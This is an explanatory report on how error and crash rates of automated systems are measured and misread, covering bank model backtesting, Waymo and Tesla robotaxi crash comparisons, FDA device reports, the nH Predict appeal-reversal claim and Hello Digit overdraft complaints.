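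Whether a bank's daily loss exceeds the forecast depends on how the loss is measured. Suppose the forecast is a loss of $10 million, and the bank's investments lose $11 million while it earns $2 million in fees. Its actual loss is $9 million, which is within the forecast, although the model underestimated the risk of the investments. The Committee therefore makes banks count exceptions twice, once using the actual result and once using the result they would have had if they had left their investments unchanged since the previous day. The higher count determines the bank's zone.

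The test assumes that days are independent, which is doubtful because large losses tend to cluster in a crisis. It treats five exceptions in one week the same as five spread over a year, although the first pattern could mean that the model reacts too slowly to a falling market and the second could be bad luck.

### What supervisors expect

US supervisors have no comparable pass mark for credit and fraud models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 advice with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They recommend that banks:

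- validate a model before its first use, except in cases such as an urgent business need;
- compare its predictions with real outcomes, and adjust or rebuild it if the errors are too large;
- keep monitoring it as customers, products and markets change;
- apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

The guidance isn't binding. The regulators won't criticize a bank simply for ignoring it, although they may still act if poor management of the bank's models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Each bank sets its own limits for acceptable error and chooses how to compare predictions with outcomes, depending partly on the data it has. A bank could therefore backtest a lending model on approved loans alone, the method that misled the researchers in the Monedo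 data.

The guidance covers machine learning models that score borrowers or flag payments, but excludes generative AI, such as LLMs, and AI agents. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

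In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for what it calls "super intelligence," mainly generative AI and agents. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, so a simple program that can send money may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework does suggest that banks monitor rare, harmful failures as well as average performance.

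Backtesting an LLM is harder if it recommends approving or refusing a loan without giving a probability of default. A bank could still count how many approved borrowers default, but it couldn't check calibration. It could also ask the LLM for a probability for each loan and later compare the probabilities with the outcomes, as it would with any other credit model. Because an LLM may answer differently each time, the bank would need to save the answer it used.

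## Crash rates of driverless cars whose mileage is known

US rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. Waymo has made that comparison, and the IIHS has made it independently with a different method.

### What the federal crash reports leave out

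NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. It wanted early signs of defects that might call for an investigation or a recall, so it used a broad definition of a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a person had taken over by then.

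Under the current version, in force since June 16, 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For cars that drive themselves, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, companies must report a crash only if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. The federal count therefore no longer includes minor crashes such as a driver backing gently into a stopped robotaxi.

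The new threshold is close to the one at which human drivers must report a crash to the police, but people often don't report. According to Waymo, NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Robotaxi companies have more reason to report, because a violation can cost them up to $27,874 a day. A light scrape that would do less than $1,000 of damage to an ordinary car can also do more than that to a robotaxi if it breaks an expensive sensor.

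A tow doesn't always indicate serious damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated cars were usually the ones hit, often while standing still, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Companies also tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight.

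In May 2026 NHTSA turned down requests to add fleet mileage to the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the reporting order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. That is reasonable for finding defects, but without mileage the public can easily misread the crash counts.

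Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But the company drove far more in 2025, and its crashes per mile fell. Of the 186 crashes in 2026 up to early October, slightly more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and the robotaxi was standing still in 82 of them.

### How Waymo builds its human baseline

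Waymo deals with the reporting differences by concentrating on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death, because these are harder to overlook. It counts a crash regardless of who was at fault or which vehicle the injured person was in. For the most serious category, it requests the police report and includes the crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury.

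The human baseline comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo adjusts the baseline for where its cars drive within each county, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

As a simplified example, suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 10% of their miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, their overall rate is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.6. A robotaxi that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate adjusted to the same mix, which is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2, or 6.2. If the robotaxi has 4 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 54% higher than the unadjusted human rate but 35% lower than the adjusted one.

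The adjustment can't account for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the baseline understates the crash rate human drivers would have at the same hours.

Waymo also raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the 32% that are not reported to the police. This means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. It makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

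### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles in them. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car also has a rate of 1 per 100 miles. Its record is the same as each human driver's, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the humans' rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles.

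Official summaries often give the number of crashes rather than the number of crashed vehicles, which makes it easy to compare robotaxis with the wrong figure. In 2022 the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. If an analyst used the lower figure, a robotaxi as safe as the average car would seem to crash about three-quarters more often. Waymo and the IIHS both count crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

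### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
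| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate in the first row would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total.

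In most of these crashes, someone else probably hit the robotaxi. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

The figure of 95% fewer serious crashes is based on only about three crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, so a 95% reduction implies about 58 crashes for human drivers. The Poisson interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1% to 15% of 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

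This interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't allow for errors in the baseline of 58, or for crashes whose severity Waymo lists as unknown because it hasn't obtained the police report. But even if missing reports doubled the count to six, the reduction would still be 90%.

The figures for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance.

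### How the IIHS counted crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the police-recorded figures for human drivers without adjusting them, and narrowed the robotaxi figures to make the two comparable. They started with every federal report on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
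| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes a person would probably or possibly report to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo with no driver | 64 |

The fourth step, which kept 22% of the crashes, required the most judgment. The researchers applied the reasonable-person standard described earlier to the company's description of each crash, ignoring the robotaxi's expensive sensors and well-known brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any crash without a majority. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises the robotaxis' crash rate.

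Waymo's 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on comparable roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Whether Waymo looks safer than human drivers depends on how the crashes are filtered. Before the fourth filtering step, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the human rate, although most of these crashes were too minor for an ordinary driver to report. If the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes they felt sure about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

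However, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected to erase Waymo's advantage. They counted 64 reportable crashes, and Waymo's cars would have had 203 at the human rate. Jang had an LLM apply a similar standard to the federal reports, and it classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, which is still 61% below the 203 expected at the human rate.

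Teoh and colleagues also checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the reports. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. Those shares work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Their total therefore looks about right, rather than conservative as they conclude, although the two measures differ on many individual crashes.

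Most of the smaller categories contain too few crashes to interpret. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that was based on only three crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's later figures, which cover more than five times the distance, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

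### Why San Francisco looks so different

The IIHS results vary by city:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is too imprecise to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The interval for Waymo's crash rate runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own count, had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance.

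San Francisco is harder to explain, because 25 crashes is a reasonable sample. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, one of its best results for any city. The IIHS figure of 35% differs partly because it includes crashes that hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS rates are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%, which is close to the 81% in Phoenix.

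Police around San Francisco seem to record relatively few minor crashes. Human drivers there had about 1.1 recorded crashes without injury per million miles, compared with 3.3 in Phoenix. Arizona requires a report at $300 of damage and California at $1,000, which probably explains some of the gap. A low count of minor human crashes makes Waymo's advantage look smaller.

The rest of the difference comes from the area each baseline covers. The IIHS used the whole urbanized region, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco. Waymo's baseline reflects the busier streets where its cars drove. The next table raises the IIHS injury rates by the same 47% that Waymo uses for unreported crashes, so most of the remaining difference is due to location.

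| City | IIHS human injury rate | Raised for unreported crashes | Waymo's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two baselines are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is some evidence that both methods are sound. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 3.6 times the regional one. With the regional baseline of 1.87, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there would be 64% instead of 90%.

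Waymo's local baseline is probably fairer for San Francisco, because a robotaxi downtown replaces a human driver there, not on a quiet road across the bay. But it depends more on modeling, which Waymo did itself. The choice of baseline greatly affects the overall reduction, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. Excluding the city lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 73%.

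Crashes that set off an airbag offer another check, because Waymo doesn't adjust them for underreporting. Its baseline for those crashes is only 46% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and its cars had 84% fewer of them than the baseline in San Francisco.

### Company data and outside checks

Waymo employees designed the comparison, and the company benefits from the result, but it publishes the data behind each figure and the method has been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* and found no type of crash in which Waymo's rate was significantly higher than that of human drivers.

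The IIHS study is stronger support, because insurers fund the institute and its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. But it used Waymo's mileage and the companies' descriptions of their crashes, so it isn't fully independent. The mileage is unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter, because Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold for its true rate of injury crashes to be average.

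The descriptions are a bigger concern. Jang gave them to the LLM without the contact data, which show where each vehicle had been hit. According to the contact data, the automated car did the hitting in 26 crashes, but the LLM identified only seven of them from the company's account. Jang's ratio of one to eight for rear-end crashes uses the contact data, so it avoids this problem. But the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than people do came from the descriptions.

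A company can also leave important facts out of a crash report. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her. Cruise later accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, but in May it declined to require outside verification.

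### Careful drivers, empty cars and deaths

The human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and drowsy drivers, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that being safer than human drivers isn't enough. Waymo replies that its cars replace average driving. It also says that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair point about the data, but it doesn't answer the objection. A group of careful drivers would have a lower rate of injury crashes than Waymo if their rate were less than 18% of the human average.

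Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains very little of their lower rate of insurance claims. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with passengers. If the crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, injury crashes would have fallen by roughly 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%.

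Empty trips also matter because a crash rate per mile doesn't account for how many miles a car drives to deliver each passenger. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. The calculation doesn't apply if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, since all of the robotaxi's miles are then extra.

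Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish a separate rate for deaths. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that could show a death rate no worse than average, but only if nobody died. At the IIHS rates for these kinds of roads, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had roughly three serious crashes, a count that includes any fatal ones. If all three were fatal, the result could easily be chance, because an average driver would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. If none were fatal, that would be strong evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

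Waymo simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like this show that the software avoids some fatal human mistakes, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

### Driving errors without a crash

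Crash rates leave out driving errors that don't cause a crash. Streetsblog lists Waymo cars that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles and parked in bike lanes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. When a car does this while no child is crossing, its miles still count but no crash is recorded, so the crash rate falls very slightly despite the error.

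Waymo says that its figures account for the danger of cars stopping unexpectedly, because it counts any crash in which another vehicle hits the stopped robotaxi. It doesn't count a crash between two other vehicles that swerve around the robotaxi. Waymo says police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash either, so including these crashes would make the comparison with human drivers unfair. The comparison is consistent, but it misses some of the harm caused by both robotaxis and human drivers. It also misses the harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed by a stopped robotaxi.

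Mileage is a poor measure of exposure for illegal passes of stopped school buses, because a robotaxi might drive thousands of miles at night and on weekends without meeting a school bus. A more useful rate would divide the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped buses encountered. If a fleet met 1,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 20 of them, its error rate would be 2%.

Robotaxis record what is around them, so companies could probably supply both numbers. A baseline for human drivers would be harder to find. People also drive past stopped school buses, but police records include only those who were caught. Cameras on the buses could count how often it happens. Federal reports won't provide these data soon, since NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses, citing the extra work for companies.

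## Crash claims, incident reports and appeals without a reliable total

Many public claims about AI errors start from a count of crashes, complaints or successful appeals. Such a count depends on three things:

reported errors = exposure × error rate × share of errors that someone reports

If one product has twice as many reports as another, it may err twice as often, have twice as many users, or have users who are twice as likely to complain.

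### Fourteen Tesla crashes in Austin

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. It had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which would mean one crash every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) repeated Electrek's conclusion that this rate was nearly four times that of human drivers.

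*By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares 14 robotaxi crashes with two estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance, about 800,000 miles. Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles implies about 3.5 human crashes, so the robotaxis had four times as many. A figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA, implies 1.6 human crashes, so the robotaxis had more than eight times as many.

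The 500,000-mile figure is the wrong one to use because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The IIHS rate for human drivers in Austin is 3.48 crashed vehicles per million miles. Both figures leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police, while Tesla's count of 14 includes a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped car.

The last row of the table therefore includes only 22% of Tesla's crashes, the share of robotaxi crashes that the IIHS researchers thought a person might report to the police.

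| Tesla crashes counted | Human baseline, per million miles | Human crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 4.37 (one per 229,000 miles) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| All 14 | 2.00 (one per 500,000 miles) | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| All 14 | 3.48 (crashed vehicles in Austin) | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 22% of 14, or about 3 | 3.48 (crashed vehicles in Austin) | 2.8 | 1.1 |

With the filter, Tesla's crash rate looks about average, but that rate is based on only three crashes. The true rate could be anywhere from a fifth to three times the human rate, so the data can't show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

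The 22% also comes from other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues judged 18% of Waymo's crashes and 35% of Cruise's reportable, and applying those shares to Tesla gives ratios of 0.9 and 1.8. Tesla also filed its reports under NHTSA's narrower 2025 rule, so a larger share of its crashes may be serious enough to report to the police. On the other hand, Teoh and colleagues had already removed crashes in parking lots, while Tesla's 14 include some.

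### What the crash descriptions added

At the time of these claims, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could check how serious the crashes were, because Tesla had redacted every description as confidential. Tesla released the descriptions in May 2026, when the total had reached 17 crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that most were not the automated system's fault. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) attributes eight to other road users, seven to contact by the automated system and two to remote human operators.

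Three of the first 14 crashes are the most likely to be reported to the police: a city bus sideswiped a stopped car, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a metal fence, and an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi, whose safety monitor then sought medical care. About three is therefore a plausible count, although another reader might reasonably choose two or five. Excluding crashes that other people caused would make the comparison unfair, because the human baseline includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

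The mileage is also uncertain. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* used a chart in Tesla's earnings report to estimate about 500,000 miles through November 2025, while Gioino gives 700,000 through the same month. With nine crashes by then, the rate is one every 56,000 or 78,000 miles. Gioino also describes the 700,000 as "paid miles." If that excludes trips without a passenger, the crash rate based on it is too high, because at least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard.

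The safety monitors bias the result in Tesla's favor because they could intervene to prevent a crash. Tesla hasn't published how often they did, so the 14 crashes don't show how often the software would have crashed without them.

### Robotaxis without safety monitors

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim depends on what Tesla considers notable, since it had already reported several driverless crashes. Even a record of no crashes over that distance would have been weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a rate of up to 7.9 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate in Austin.

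The newsletter writer Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Their 24 crashes amount to about 12 per million miles, or 3.4 times the rate for human drivers in Austin. If only 22% of those crashes are counted, about five remain and the ratio falls to 0.7, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.7. The interval has narrowed because the mileage has more than doubled, but it still includes crash rates both lower and higher than that of human drivers.

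The robotaxi crash rate probably fell, although Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. It cites a rise in driverless crashes from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But if the mileage figures are comparable, the cars had at most nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles and at least 15 in the next 1.6 million. Total miles grew about fivefold while total crashes grew less than threefold.

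Crash counts for a new model are even easier to misread. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, within two months of its public launch. Four involved versions with a human supervisor, and there is no mileage for either the supervised or the unsupervised versions.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

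Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that customers use in their own cars, are biased in the opposite direction. In 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had counted crashes in its own cars only if an airbag went off, but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Many crashes disable a car without setting off an airbag.

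Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average car. By that measure, Teslas using FSD or Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system, went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, not ten times.

Benedetti cautioned that even the factor of three doesn't mean FSD is three times safer, because other problems remain:

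- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8. Newer cars of most brands have features such as automatic emergency braking, so some of the difference would exist without FSD.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30.
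- Drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla's data show that they use it mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are less common than on city streets.

The size of the second bias is unknown. A driver who takes control ten seconds before a crash may be trying to escape a situation that FSD created, or may cause the crash alone. The five-second window misses some crashes that FSD led to, and the 30-second window includes some that the driver alone caused.

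Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its safety page, it says the five-second window is a way to include crashes in which FSD switches off, or the driver switches it off, shortly before impact, which is better than counting only crashes with FSD still on. Tesla also acknowledges there that a poor cellular connection or damaged communications equipment can stop it from recording a crash, according to a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The senators point out that this could leave out some of the most serious crashes. They asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims and to require companies to report mileage and the methods behind their safety statistics.

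Tesla improved one part of its method in November 2025 by removing Autopilot from the FSD figures. Autopilot is meant for highways, so including it had raised the average distance between crashes. The company then claimed that FSD was seven times safer, but it still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If that mismatch inflates the new figure as much as it did the old one, the ratio falls to about two, before any correction for the age of the cars or the kinds of road.

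Tesla also publishes a comparison with its own cars driven without Autopilot, which removes much of the difference in vehicle age. Gioino reports one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 963,000 miles without it in late 2025. The crash rate without Autopilot was almost seven times as high, but highway driving could explain much of the difference.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly on. The federal records behind their report are redacted, and a report that the system was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash. Without the miles driven, the three crashes also can't show whether the death rate with these systems is higher or lower than that of other cars.

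### Reports about medical devices

In the US, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports but warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs. Nobody has to say how many times the device was used, several people may report one event, and the FDA often can't confirm the cause.

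Errors by AI products can also go unreported because a wrong answer may not look like a malfunction. If software misses a tumor that the radiologist spots, the radiologist will probably just correct the result without reporting it. If both miss it, the error may surface years later, when nobody connects it with the software. A program that crashes during an operation is much more likely to be reported, even if it does less harm.

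TruDi is a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. According to a February 2026 Reuters article, it had fewer than ten reports of malfunctions or injuries before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterward. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that AI made the system less accurate. Surgeons may have used it in many more operations, and lawsuits or publicity may have prompted more reports. The manufacturer says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

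Recalls are easier to count, but they don't give an error rate either. A 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorized by the FDA, or 6%, had been recalled at least once. That is a share of devices, not of scans or diagnoses, and a recall might concern a rare software fault or a flaw that affects every patient. A device without a recall may be reliable, or it may have so few users that nobody has noticed its faults. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products are more widely used.

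Recalls can still show what tends to go wrong and when. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason for a recall, and about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization. Hospitals could use this timing to decide when to check a new product most closely.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an AI tool called nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after leaving the hospital. The families sued on behalf of members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's Medicare program. They allege that the company used the tool's estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care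 and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 20 of 10,000 denials (0.2%) and 18 appeals succeeded, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

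Patients who appeal are probably not typical of everyone who is denied. Someone with a strong case and a supportive doctor has more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But the sickest patients may be least able to appeal, so many of the worst mistakes could go unchallenged. The direction of the bias is uncertain, although 90% is probably too high an estimate of the error rate.

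Even a correct error rate for denials would leave out every patient whose care the insurer approved, including any the tool assessed correctly, so it would not be the tool's error rate. A reversal doesn't prove that the original estimate was wrong, because the patient's doctor may have sent new records or the patient may have become sicker. If an employee overruled the tool, the mistake might be the employee's.

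High reversal rates are also common across Medicare Advantage, whether or not AI is involved. The health policy group KFF found that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. The requests covered many kinds of care, so they aren't a perfect baseline for nH Predict, but they make a 90% reversal rate look much less unusual.

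KFF's figures also give a more useful lower limit on the error rate, since appeals overturned about 9.6% of all denials, or roughly 300,000 decisions in a year. That is a serious problem for patients even if every other denial was correct. To estimate the full error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give an estimate to within about 5 percentage points. To isolate the tool's contribution, they would also need its original estimates and a sample of approvals.

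### Complaints about a savings algorithm

Hello Digit, a US financial technology company, offered an app that used an algorithm to calculate how much money to move from a customer's checking account into savings. The company promised customers that the app would not cause overdrafts and promised to reimburse them if it did. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that the algorithm regularly caused overdrafts and that the company had refused some requests for reimbursement. The CFPB fined Hello Digit $2.7 million.

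According to the CFPB, customers had made nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement since 2017. We can't calculate an error rate from this because the number of transfers is missing. There would have been about one request per 100 transfers if the app had made 7 million transfers, or one per 1,000 if it had made 70 million. Even the request rate wouldn't exactly match the share of transfers that caused an overdraft, because some customers never asked for their money back and others may have blamed the app for an overdraft they caused themselves.

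The CFPB didn't need a precise error rate to act, because the company had promised that overdrafts wouldn't happen, but a bank choosing between two savings algorithms would need one. The bank could check the account balance in the days after each transfer and count the overdrafts that would not have happened without the transfer. Dividing that count by the number of transfers would give an error rate that doesn't depend on customer complaints.

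The CFPB's public complaint database has the same limits. The bureau warns that complaints are not a statistical sample of customers' experiences and that readers should consider each company's size. Customers are also more likely to complain about errors they can see. An overdraft appears on a bank statement, but a loan applicant whom a model wrongly scores as risky may never learn of the error.

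### Failures that no test looked for

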